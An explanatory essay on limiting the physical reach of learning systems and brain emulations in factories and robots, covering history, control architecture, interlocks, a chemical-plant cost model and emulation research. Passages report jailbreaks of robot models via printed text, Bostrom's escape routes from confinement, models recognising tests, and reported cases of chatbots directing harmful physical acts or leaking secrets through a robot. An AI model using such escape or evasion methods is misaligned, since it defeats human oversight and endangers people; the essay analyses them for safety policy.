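# Whether brain-emulating computers and other learning systems should control factories and robots, and how to limit their reach

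## The proposal, and how a computer comes to control a machine

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes largely from training or experience rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and the neural networks that steer driverless cars. Some people propose that powerful learning systems should not operate factories or direct robots. The proposal also covers brain-emulating computers, which copy either the principles by which brains work (brain-like AI) or one particular brain (whole brain emulation).

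The proposal limits a system's reach, meaning the things in the physical world that it can change, directly or through other machines and people. A computer that forecasts rainfall has little reach if it only displays a number on a screen, but a great deal if that number also opens the gates of a dam. A capability restriction is a rule or device that limits what a system can do, whatever its goals. Training a system to behave well is different because the system can still do the things it was trained to avoid.

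### Strong and weak versions

The strong form of the proposal would bar all learning systems from operating factories or directing robots. Nobody has traced it to a single author, and published versions tend to be weaker. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, a 2025 commentary, comes close. It concerns superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds people in depth, speed and clarity of thought. It argues that if such a system could also move about the world, people would lose control of that world because the system could replicate in ways nobody could stop. This argument applies to very advanced AI in robots but does not extend to simpler learning systems, such as a trained vision system on a packing line.

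Other versions narrow the rule by system, by function or by condition. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, outlines a ban that covers only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies restrict AI by function. Their December 2025 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, accepts AI in power plants and waterworks but says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there.

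Engineers had drawn a similar line earlier. The standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the branch of engineering that keeps dangerous equipment from hurting people, and it grades safety functions from SIL 1 (the least demanding) to SIL 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. This advice is not a prohibition, and it concerns safety functions, so a learning system could still run the machine that those functions protect. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from non-AI safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, which a blanket rule would not do.

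The mildest versions of the proposal set conditions but ban nothing outright. *Embodied AI* (2025), which covers AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world, recommends mandatory testing and certification, as well as clearer rules on who is liable for harm.

Read literally, the strong form of the proposal would require plant owners to remove models they already use. According to CISA, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing and keeping equipment in a known safe state. Anyone drafting a rule therefore has to decide early whether it is meant to block new systems or remove existing ones, because the costs are very different.

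### How the idea developed

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who coined the word cybernetics for the science of communication and control, came near to the strong form in 1949, though his reasons had little to do with runaway machines. An industrial corporation had asked him for advice on automatic controls. He refused, and explained why in his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), addressed to the head of the American car workers' union. He wrote that the technical answer was easy. A small, fast computer would take readings from photocells and thermometers, turn shafts with its output, and receive the positions of the shafts in return. He predicted that this would lead to a factory without employees and to disastrous unemployment. He offered to back the union whether it chose to make such machines itself or to suppress the idea completely. He also warned that his refusal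 would not stop others, since the method was obvious enough for them to find.

In the same year, Edmund Berkeley (1949) devoted the last chapter of his popular book on computers, *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, to how society might control them. He rejected the argument that a machine that only thinks is harmless because it produces only information, since people build such machines in order to act on the results. A guided missile, for example, has a mechanical brain only so that it can reach its target. Berkeley therefore focused on controlling the combination of a machine that thinks with a machine that acts, which he called the robot machine. He doubted that robot machines would turn on people of their own accord. He thought the physical danger came from antisocial people who got access to the controls, and he saw unemployment as the other main harm.

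He proposed mostly institutional remedies. Many classes of robot machine would stay privately owned but publicly regulated, like railways and banks. The Department of Defense would keep close control of guided missiles and automatic gunfire. An international agency would inspect the factories able to make such weapons, and also the problems that people were solving on giant brains, since a computer could help to design weapons of mass destruction. At home he wanted a public body for study, education, advice and "some measure of control", something like an atomic energy commission and a "Robot Machine Commission" combined.

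Berkeley expected automatic factories and wanted a fair division of the gains. He did not ask anywhere in the chapter to keep thinking machines out of factories. He was not confident about his own scheme, which assumed that people would be reasonable, an assumption he called glaringly impractical. He thought ignorance would fade but prejudice and narrow loyalties would not, and he could not name an existing organisation with both the strength and the vision for the job.

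Wiener took his warning to the public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950 and revised in 1954. The revised text describes a car factory with a computer at its centre, instruments for sense organs, and "effectors" such as valve-turning motors and electric clutches. Wiener compared the whole factory to a complete animal, in contrast to the "isolated brain" of a computer that depends on people for its experiences and its effects. He expected such factories to arrive in ten to twenty years, or in less than five if a major war came. He was again alarmed about jobs, because he saw the automatic machine as the economic equivalent of slave labour and thought anyone competing with it would have to accept a slave's terms.

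He was, if anything, in favour of automatic control on grounds of physical safety. In plants too dangerous for many workers, he wanted engineers to work out emergency responses in advance and build them into the machines, rather than rely on somebody's excited judgment. Railway signal towers did much the same by locking switches and signals together. Oil-cracking and chemical works already ran this way.

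People were also discussing the other half of the proposal, machines that direct machines. TIME reported that at a New York management dinner in Wiener's honour, the public administration expert Luther Gulick said the new machines could start other machines, monitor them and correct their action. Gulick, too, was worried mainly about employment.

By 1960 the argument had shifted to machines that learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to draughts programs that could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. The evidence was modest, but the designers no longer fully controlled what these programs did. Loss of control mattered more in factories and weapons, because such machines work faster than people can follow, and a person may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. Wiener argued that an off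 switch does not solve this, because whoever holds it also needs to know in time that something is wrong. He compared the situation to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand, for lack of feedback about the body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

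Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. The bottle factory example supports his point about reports better than his point about speed. Six months is ample time for a human to step in, but the owner lacked information about the market.

Four years later, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* printed two views that still divide people. Wiener said that nobody could destroy the possibility of using computers, but that people could choose not to use them in particular situations, just as a country need not use a new weapon as soon as it has one. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, compared stopping such technology to stopping a river, and advised building dams and waterworks to control the flow.

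In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues list example policies for mobile robots. One would ban AGI from the operating systems of robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, which would instead run on narrow AI made for navigation and the task in hand. Another would stop AGI from building or downloading robot controllers without direct human authorisation. The other examples range from speed limits to wired-only software updates. They say these policies need careful weighing, and they think broad bans on robots are neither desirable nor feasible in most settings. The first ban also leaves a gap, because they would allow an AGI model to generate the narrow system and so shape everything the robot does without running on it.

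### One command, from model to motor

A restriction has to act somewhere between a computation and a movement, so it helps to trace one command from start to finish. In an example factory cell, an arm lifts a machined part out of a tray and sets it in a test fixture. A language model runs the cell as an AI agent, which means it takes actions through software tools over many steps. The model receives the day's orders and a description of the tray, and it produces text, which cannot move the arm by itself. The text is a request in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool, "move part", and values such as slot 4, fixture 2 and half a metre per second.

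The tool is an ordinary program that reads the request, checks that the values make sense and turns them into a message for the shop floor. The message then crosses from the office network into the operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. Engineers commonly map a plant with the Purdue model, which puts sensors and actuators at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervision of a line at level 2, supervision of the site at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, and predictive models at levels 0 to 3. The request in this example starts near the top and has several levels to cross.

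The controller, near the bottom of these layers, is the computer that reads a machine's sensors and sends commands to its actuators, the parts such as motors and valves that turn signals into physical action. The arm's controller looks up the positions of slot 4 and fixture 2, works out a path between them and converts the path into target angles for each joint. Many times a second, it sends new targets to the motor drives, compares them with the measured angles and corrects the difference. The drives feed current to the motors, a valve closes the gripper, and the part moves. A sensor in the fixture then detects the part, and a confirmation goes back up through the same layers to the model as new text.

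An interlock is a device outside this path, separate from the main controller, that blocks or stops a dangerous action. A typical one is a switch on the cell's gate that cuts power to the drives when someone opens the gate. The model's request never passes through the switch, so no request can change what the switch does.

Simple arithmetic illustrates Wiener's worry about speed. If an arm's tip moves at one metre per second and a person needs one second to notice a fault and hit the stop button, the tip travels a metre before it starts to brake. A check run inside the controller every four milliseconds would detect the same fault within about four millimetres of travel.

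Some robots have a much shorter path. A learned model inside the controller can take in camera images and output joint movements directly, which removes the tool and the network crossing, along with any limits placed there. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that industrial safety standards were written on the assumption that engineers could map an arm's path and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it, and that no cage will work for a machine that makes up its plan as it goes. That seems right for a robot moving freely around a kitchen, but less convincing for an arm on a fixed base, because the length of its links limits its reach. A fence beyond that reach works the same whatever software moves the arm, although a thrown part might still clear it.

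### Knowledge, decisions and movement

Limits along the path restrict different things. Some restrict what the system knows, some what it may decide, and some what it can physically move. For the arm in the example they might look like this:

| Point on the path | A limit that fits there | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and instructions | Leave out plant drawings, passwords and the programs of other cells | Knowledge |
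| The model's list of tools | Offer "move part" and nothing else | Decisions |
| The software tool | Accept only known slots and fixtures; send anything unusual to a person | Decisions |
| The network crossing | Pass one type of message from one sender | Decisions |
| The controller | Reject any target outside the operating envelope | Movement |
| Drives and motors | Fit weaker motors, a ceiling on current, mechanical end stops | Movement |
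| The interlock | Cut power when the gate opens | Movement |
| The return path | Report "part in place" and withhold the camera feed | Knowledge |

The operating envelope is the range of speeds, forces, positions, temperatures and other conditions within which a machine may run. ISO (2021) used a similar idea to set the scope of a technical report on machinery. The report covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits and excludes learning designed to act beyond them with unpredictable effects. The limits on decisions come from computer security. Least privilege means that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. Deny by default means that the tool or the network refuses every action that nobody has expressly allowed.

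Restricting a system's knowledge, decisions or movement does little to restrict the other two. A thermostat has almost no knowledge but can turn on a furnace, and a system that could design a chemical plant may have no actuator. Berkeley's inspectors, who would have read the problems put to giant brains, would have restricted knowledge but not movement. CISA's statement on language models concerns decisions, so a plant could follow it fully while a language model moved heavy parts, as long as something else made the safety decisions. The main advantage of limits on movement is that they hold even when the system has too much knowledge or makes bad decisions. But they also apply when a faster or stronger arm would be useful.

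In a passage on chess machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener drew a related distinction between preferences and constraints. A learning machine has a preference if it leans statistically towards some behaviour but may do otherwise, and a constraint if part of its behaviour is rigid and unalterable. He warned that if the rules of chess are left as preferences, a machine that can learn may turn without notice into one doing a completely different task. If the rules are built in as constraints, the machine can still learn tactics. In the factory cell, a model trained to keep the arm slow has a preference, while a speed limit in the controller is a constraint only as long as the model cannot change the controller's settings.

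## Whether to restrict: the arguments for and against

A limit that a machine cannot get around also stops some useful work, so the case for a restriction depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it stops. Supporters argue mainly that physical harm has special features that justify restrictions. Opponents reply that much of the danger lies elsewhere and that the limits stop too much useful work.

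### Less reach, less direct damage

The simplest argument for restriction is that a computer can damage the physical world directly only through the actuators it commands, and people choose which actuators to connect. Connecting fewer reduces the direct damage the computer can do. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) says that AI at the time could do harm only through the power that people put directly in its control.

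A model without a body usually needs a person's help to do physical harm, and the person may refuse or lose interest. The Physical AI Safety Institute, in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), calls this dependence a bottleneck and cites a pending lawsuit in which Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage an accident that would destroy a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home, but a robot under the model's control might have kept waiting.

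The same case shows that the weak point in the argument is the word "directly". If the allegation is true, the lack of an actuator did not stop the model from trying. The conclusion holds almost completely for a narrow controller. A program that has learned to set two valves, and can send only valve positions, does nothing once an engineer disconnects it. But a language model with an internet connection still has other ways to act after an engineer disconnects the machinery.

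### Harm that nobody can undo

A robot's mistake can cause permanent harm, such as a crushed hand, whereas people can often reverse a software error by restoring a backup. Trial and error is a bad way to learn when the first mistake is permanent, so it makes sense to set limits before a system starts work. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, argued in 2026 that irreversibility is the most dangerous property of AI that acts directly on the physical world.

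Some of the harm they describe comes well after the robot's movement. A robot might hand a knife to a toddler, or an automated laboratory might make and release a hazardous compound. They say existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact, which would leave out both examples. Withdrawing a faulty system is also slower, because shutting down a fleet of robots may mean visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would speed this up, but it would also give attackers a way in. Over time, companies may rebuild a warehouse or port to suit machines while staff lose the practical knowledge to run it, making it hard to return to human operation.

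In practice, software can also do permanent harm, for example by leaking a secret, and a robot that drops a box has usually done none. People are injured when they work without the machine too, and those injuries last just as long. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to set stricter limits on machines that handle heavier, more energetic or more toxic materials, with tight limits around a chlorine tank and very light ones on a packing line.

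### One fault in many machines

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier gave two reasons to worry about catastrophes from AI and robots: they affect the world physically, and they are vulnerable to what security engineers call class breaks. A class break is a flaw that may expose every system of the same kind. For example, a software flaw in an electronic lock may let a burglar open every door with that type of lock, whereas picking a mechanical lock opens only one door.

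Vermeer and colleagues rely on the same idea in their threat analysis. Robots that run the same software have the same weaknesses, and an attacker who controls thousands of them can coordinate the damage. A lone criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone, an organised group might run a terror campaign, and a hostile state or a misaligned AGI might attack a whole region.

Their main scenario is an attack on the ports of Long Beach and Los Angeles. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the highways so emergency services cannot get through, and autonomous locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work nearby. The attack damages a significant part of the country's petroleum refining and disrupts a third of its container shipping. Repairs are slow because people no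 longer trust the robots and too few trained workers remain to replace them.

This could happen only if the attackers had explosives and an AI able to coordinate the operation, and the region was already full of capable robots and driverless trains. Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. Even without the full scenario, they want designers to favour specialised robots and leave out any function the job does not need, because a hacked Roomba can do far less than a hacked humanoid.

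Schneier also gives a reason to doubt that learning is the main problem. He wrote in 2018 that most of the security risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with human drivers. A rule limited to learning systems would not cover those human-driven cars, whereas a rule on remote updates would cover both kinds.

Learning does give attackers some new openings. According to *Embodied AI*, robots run by language models inherit the models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Alt and colleagues describe trials on real robots in which researchers got past safety mechanisms with text on posters and bags, in varied lighting and from different angles. One poster could presumably affect every robot that runs the same model.

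The argument is strong for large mobile fleets that share a model and take updates remotely, but weak for a controller trained for one tower in one plant.

### Limits that do not depend on motives

Nobody can yet reliably check a learned system's motives, but a well-built limit works whatever those motives are. That gives anyone who has to deploy such systems now a reason to limit them.

The Physical AI Safety Institute gives evidence that good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to robots. In an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude steered a robot, photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and gave the pictures to the user, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

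Robot foundation models, which turn plain instructions such as "tidy the kitchen" into movements, differ further from chatbots. Developers often start with a model trained on images and text, and reassign the least-used items in its vocabulary to stand for movements. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots remotely. The institute's founders discovered that some of the original model's concepts survive this retraining and play a part in how it reasons about behaviour. Researchers still have a poor understanding of how those concepts combine with the new movement vocabulary.

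The institute uses these gaps to argue for more research. By mid-2026, companies had raised over $18.7 billion for robot models and humanoids, while dedicated safety funding, as far as the institute knew, was close to zero. It thinks this research is feasible because researchers can adapt methods from older robotics and from language models.

The funding comparison probably overstates the neglect. It leaves out decades of work on safe industrial robots, which the institute acknowledges but considers too narrow, and the institute published the figures while asking for donations. Its technical worry is more persuasive. Published robot models typically succeed on 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests, and the institute expects customers to reject machines that fail so often. It worries more about a model that passes its tests and then causes harm in an unusual setting. Alt and colleagues expect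 advanced models to recognise simulated tests as tests, and they point out that realistic physical tests are slow and expensive.

If they are right, research will not settle the question of motives soon, and limits will have to provide protection in the meantime. This argument applies only to limits that are constraints in Wiener's sense. A robot with hands might remove a guard bolted to its body, so a fence around the robot is safer.

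### Ways past a limit

A capable system can also do harm without actuators. It can write malicious code, or persuade or pay people to act. A rule about factories and robots doesn't restrict any of these actions, so if they are enough to cause a disaster, the rule cannot prevent it. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers the extreme case of an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. The Oracle's answers might still be dangerous in themselves, and its owners could use them destructively.

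Closing one route is still worthwhile if the others are slower or pass through people who can refuse. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared an AI that controls manipulators with one that can only produce a blueprint for people to inspect and build. He thought the speed gained by removing the people hardly justified the loss of protection. His argument depends on inspectors being able to tell a good blueprint from a dangerous one, which seems reasonable to expect for a pipe layout but much less so for a new molecule.

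Bostrom thought physical confinement was easy to set up, would work on systems whose designers gave no thought to safety, and was unlikely to cause a disaster of its own. But he did not think it would reliably hold a superintelligence. A computer with no manipulators might still send radio signals by the way it moves electrons through its circuits. A metal mesh would block them, but he wondered how many similar gaps nobody had noticed. The system may also persuade or trick the people who talk to it into letting it out. Designers could make the system less intelligent, but a small reduction may not be enough, and a large one would leave ordinary software.

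He concluded that capability control is "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Unless people mean to keep a superintelligence confined for ever, they will eventually have to give it acceptable goals. Limits could protect them while they work on those goals. He also thought several independent safeguards should be better than one.

Bostrom's argument is about superintelligence and weakens quickly for simpler systems, so someone can accept it and still trust an interlock in a chemical plant today. A controller that has learned to hold the liquid level in a tower does not search for flaws in the pressure switch. Limits are therefore least reliable for systems that could plan a way around them, which are also the systems whose motives matter most.

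### Rivals who do not comply

Even a perfect limit binds only the people who adopt it. Wiener made this point about his own refusal to advise on automatic factories. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, applies it to AI. It argues that limits mostly delay a superintelligence, so somebody else's unrestricted system may overtake the restricted one. The careful party would then have accepted the restriction without making the world safer. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic.

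Vermeer and colleagues see similar problems with banning robots. The interested parties would first have to agree that a ban was necessary, and in most cases the robots' usefulness might outweigh the risk. Malicious builders would ignore a ban. Legitimate companies might follow its wording but evade its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. They also warn that Chinese firms, already prominent in humanoid robots, could come to dominate the industry.

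A country's restrictions can protect its people from local harm even if rivals don't adopt them. If a plant in Texas releases toxic gas, the people who breathe it are mostly in Texas, so a safety rule there protects them whatever other countries do, though it may cost the owner some business. Rivals defeat the purpose of a restriction only when one party's machine can harm everybody, as an uncontrolled superintelligence might. Preventing loss of control therefore probably requires an international agreement.

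### The work forgone

A restriction that works also means giving up any learning system that would do a job more safely or cheaply than the alternative, and people may have to keep doing dangerous work. *Embodied AI* mentions driverless cars for people with mobility impairments, and farm and factory jobs that may lack workers as populations age. Alt and colleagues hope for much cheaper houses, medicines and food.

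Much of this is still a hope, but a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has put a learning controller to work. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (Control Global, 2026) describes a tower where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and capture as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed the task. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a controller by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and entered the acceptable ones by hand. It controlled the valves directly only after this trial, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active.

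The first continuous run lasted 35 days in early 2022, and the controller has now been in use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control, and said that ending manual inputs helped to prevent human error. The 40% covers only the steam that had kept the liquid level steady, not the whole plant's use. Yokogawa supplied the system and sponsored the Control Global article, so an outside audit would be useful.

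A fair estimate of the loss from a ban compares a learning system with the next best method. ENEOS kept its conventional controllers wherever they worked well, so a ban would make no difference there. The loss would fall mostly on the few tasks that still needed constant human attention.

### Brooks's test for a rule

In a late 2017 blog post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed a useful test for calls to control AI. Anyone who wants a rule should name a person who would have to behave differently, describe the change, and explain how it would make the world safer. He said he had heard many people insist on controlling AI, but nobody had suggested an explicit law.

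"Powerful AI must stay out of critical infrastructure" is inadequate as a rule because it does not say who must do what. A better rule might forbid a plant owner to connect a learned controller to a reactor's feed valve unless a separate pressure switch can shut the valve before the reactor bursts. A total ban would also make clear who must act. The operators at Yokkaichi, for example, would have to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. Supporters of the ban would still have to show that this makes anyone safer.

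Brooks also advised legislators to ban harmful acts and leave the technology alone. Engineers reached the Moon and built precise cruise missiles without modern AI, so he expected a ban on AI in weapons to change nothing. The Yokkaichi tower is evidence that technologies are not so interchangeable. If they were, a ban on learning systems would also do very little harm, because another method would do the same work. Brooks considered the machine learning of 2017 narrow and not especially powerful. That premise is badly out of date, but his test does not depend on it.

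### Three policies for one chemical plant

Suppose the owner of a US chemical plant wants to use a learned controller for one processing unit. Under a ban, no learning system may send commands to the equipment, so operators and conventional controllers keep running the unit. Under conditional permission, the owner may use the controller after simulator tests and a period of human review, with fixed limits and separate interlocks, much as ENEOS did. Under ordinary product safety law, the owner needs no special approval, but general plant safety rules apply, and the owner or supplier may have to pay for any damage.

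Chemical plants have accidents even without learning systems, so the comparison needs a baseline accident rate. PCI (2026), a trade magazine for the coatings industry, found 133 reportable releases in the federal database for a single year. Government data for 2004 to 2013 show 530 accidents at the 1,465 chemical manufacturing sites in the federal risk management programme, or about one accident per site every 28 years (a 3.6% chance each year).

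*ARRR Presentation January 2025 Business Meeting* (2025), from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), covers 26 releases that killed five people, seriously injured 17 and caused $700 million in property damage. At an assumed $13 million for each death and $1 million for each serious injury, the releases cost about $30 million each on average. Multiplying this by 3.6% gives an expected accident cost of about $1.1 million a year. This figure is probably too high, because the 530 accidents include smaller ones.

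*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports early results from the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where learned controllers cut the use of steam and amine, a solvent that removes acid gases, by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%. If the US unit spends $5 million a year on steam and solvent and $4 million on power, cutting the first by 12% and the second by 5% would save $800,000 a year.

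The remaining inputs are guesses. Safeguards cost $200,000 a year under conditional permission. The learned controller raises the accident rate by 10% with those safeguards and by 50% without them. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| Policy | Expected accident cost | Extra safeguards | Savings | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Conditional permission | 1.21 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
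| Ordinary product safety law | 1.65 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Conditional permission does slightly better than the alternatives on these numbers. The Environmental Protection Network, in *EPN comments on accidental release prevention requirements* (2026), counts 335 US accidents with effects beyond the site from 2014 to 2023 and about $540 million in damage a year, or roughly $16 million per accident. At this lower cost per accident, conditional permission leads ordinary law by only about $30,000 a year.

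The effect on the accident rate matters more. If the safeguards prevent an increase of less than about 18 percentage points, they cost more than they save, and ordinary law is the best choice. If the controller adds no accidents, or prevents some by reducing human error as Yokogawa suggests, the ban is the worst option. The ban is better than conditional permission only if the controller raises the accident rate by more than about 55% despite the safeguards.

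Ordinary accidents are therefore a weak reason for a ban, but the risk of a rare disaster could be a strong one. Suppose the worst event at the plant would cost $10 billion. Before counting that risk, conditional permission is worth $490,000 a year more than the ban. An extra chance of disaster of about one in 20,000 each year would cancel that difference. For ordinary law, the break-even chance is about one in 40,000. Ordinary law also gives the owner too little reason to prevent the disaster, because a company worth $500 million cannot pay $10 billion in damages.

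No operating record comes close to ruling out a risk that small. By a standard rule of thumb, a system would need about 60,000 plant-years without a disaster before anyone could be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below one in 20,000. The Yokkaichi controller has run for a little over four years. Long quiet periods can also be misleading if a controller keeps learning on the job. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", a fault that engineers found in early adaptive controllers. While a plant ran steadily, its signals carried too little information, and the controller's model of the plant slowly drifted. After a long stable period, the controller suddenly began to oscillate. A permit could address this by requiring the owner to freeze the model after testing.

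Engineers have to estimate the chance of a disaster from the design, and the estimate depends mostly on whether the interlock fails independently of the controller. Suppose the controller issues a potentially disastrous command once in 50 years, and the interlock fails to stop one such command in 1,000. The yearly chance of disaster is then one in 50,000, and conditional permission is still better than the ban. If the interlock fails once in 400 times, the two policies are equally good. Anything that makes both fail together, such as a shared network password or a controller able to look for the interlock's weaknesses, favours the ban. A valve controller is unlikely to look for weaknesses, but the risk is much more serious with a general AI agent that has access to the plant's engineering files.

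Using the same controller in 1,000 plants does not change the expected number of accidents if each plant's risk stays the same, even if the accidents happen together. The expected damage rises if simultaneous accidents are each more destructive, as in the port scenario, where blocked roads keep the fire crews away. It also rises if a flaw that gives access to every plant attracts attackers who would not target a single site.

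The safeguards may weaken after approval. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how a good safety record leads to complacency and daily practice drifts from written procedure, so a permit would need repeat inspections. The general rules behind the third policy may also change. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), still pending in July 2026, would loosen parts of the federal programme to reduce the burden on industry. The Environmental Protection Network opposes several of the changes and says that repeat accidents at the same sites show continuing gaps. If the looser rules let accident rates rise, ordinary product safety law would become a worse choice for this plant even if the learned controller worked as before.

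## What changes if the computer emulates a brain

The cost comparison for the chemical plant assumed that the controller had no interests of its own. A computer that emulates a brain might have motives that nobody chose for the job, and it might be wronged by the restrictions placed on it.

### How far the work has come

Developers of brain-like AI want to copy the brain's way of learning, which doesn't require copying anyone's memories. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins focuses on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that does much of the work of vision, language and planning. He thinks it uses one learning method throughout, and that engineers could copy this method without copying the rest of the brain. He has a framework for the method but no finished program. Tools for such work are improving. *BrainFuse* (2026) combines realistic models of neurons with the training methods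 of ordinary AI. It has modeled the circuit that connects sensing to movement in a roundworm, and has run an established simulation of a patch of cortex on a single graphics card.

Whole brain emulation aims to reproduce a brain so closely that the copy behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to match the original's outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if someone asks about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. In a control room, a simulated operator trained on records of normal shifts might do well until an emergency the records did not cover.

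The fruit fly has the largest nervous system that anyone has mapped completely. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Within two weeks of its release, people had posted videos of "fly brains" playing computer games and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most did not run the full loop from senses to movement. One had learned a single song in a rhythm game and could not play others. Some projects had trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, so the wiring hardly mattered. The map also lacks much of what a working copy needs, including the exact strength and delay of each connection.

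An earlier fly attracted bolder claims. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* disputed the claim, and Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly a work in progress. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains two of its limits. The scan covered only the brain, so the team could not trace the real motor neurons and instead linked brain signals to the body model's own movement patterns. The connections also never change, so the fly cannot form long-term memories.

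Models of mammal brains have grown much faster than the brain maps they are based on. A simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in a human brain, on 11.2 million processor cores in Shenzhen. They derived the model from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot show individual neurons. To save memory, the program regenerates connections by a fixed procedure when it needs them instead of storing them all. The network's wiring is roughly human, but it is not a copy of any person's brain.

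| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What models have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Reproduced basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Predicted neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with checking still under way | Ran a cortex of 9 million neurons |
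| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Ran at full size with estimated wiring |

Zanichelli and colleagues report that no existing model scores well on every feature they rated, and that researchers do not yet know which biological details an emulation needs. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects the first human brain on a computer within a few decades, though not a few years. AI could speed this up by automating parts of the research, but people still have to slice, stain and image the tissue.

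No emulated person is available to run a factory, so a rule about emulated people would not change what any plant owner does today. A robot advertised as having a fly's brain may run on an ordinary trained network, and an inspector should treat it as one.

### Hawkins's map and Byrnes's judge

Jeff Hawkins has the best-known argument that brain-like AI would be safe by nature. In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, which a person can then use to predict and plan. His 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* compares the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a village without wanting to go there. In his view, hunger, fear and ambition come from older parts of the brain, which engineers could leave out. A copy of the neocortex alone would have no motives, including any wish to copy itself, unless somebody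 designed them in.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that the neocortex and its helper regions learn a model and that motivation comes from elsewhere. But he argues that a machine with no motivation would not do much work. Hawkins himself says that nobody wants to send robot builders to Mars and find them lying in the sun. Somebody has to add a second part, which Byrnes calls the Judge, to score the plans suggested by the part that learns the model.

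He then asks what code the Judge should contain. It cannot be another intelligent system with a full understanding of the world, because it would then need motives too. If it is a simple program, it can recognise that a finished Mars base is good but cannot recognise a lubricant. It has to learn by working backwards from the finished base. The planner imagines that an oxygen machine will help to finish the base, so the Judge stores a good score for the oxygen machine. The machine needs a gear and the gear needs a lubricant, so they get good scores too.

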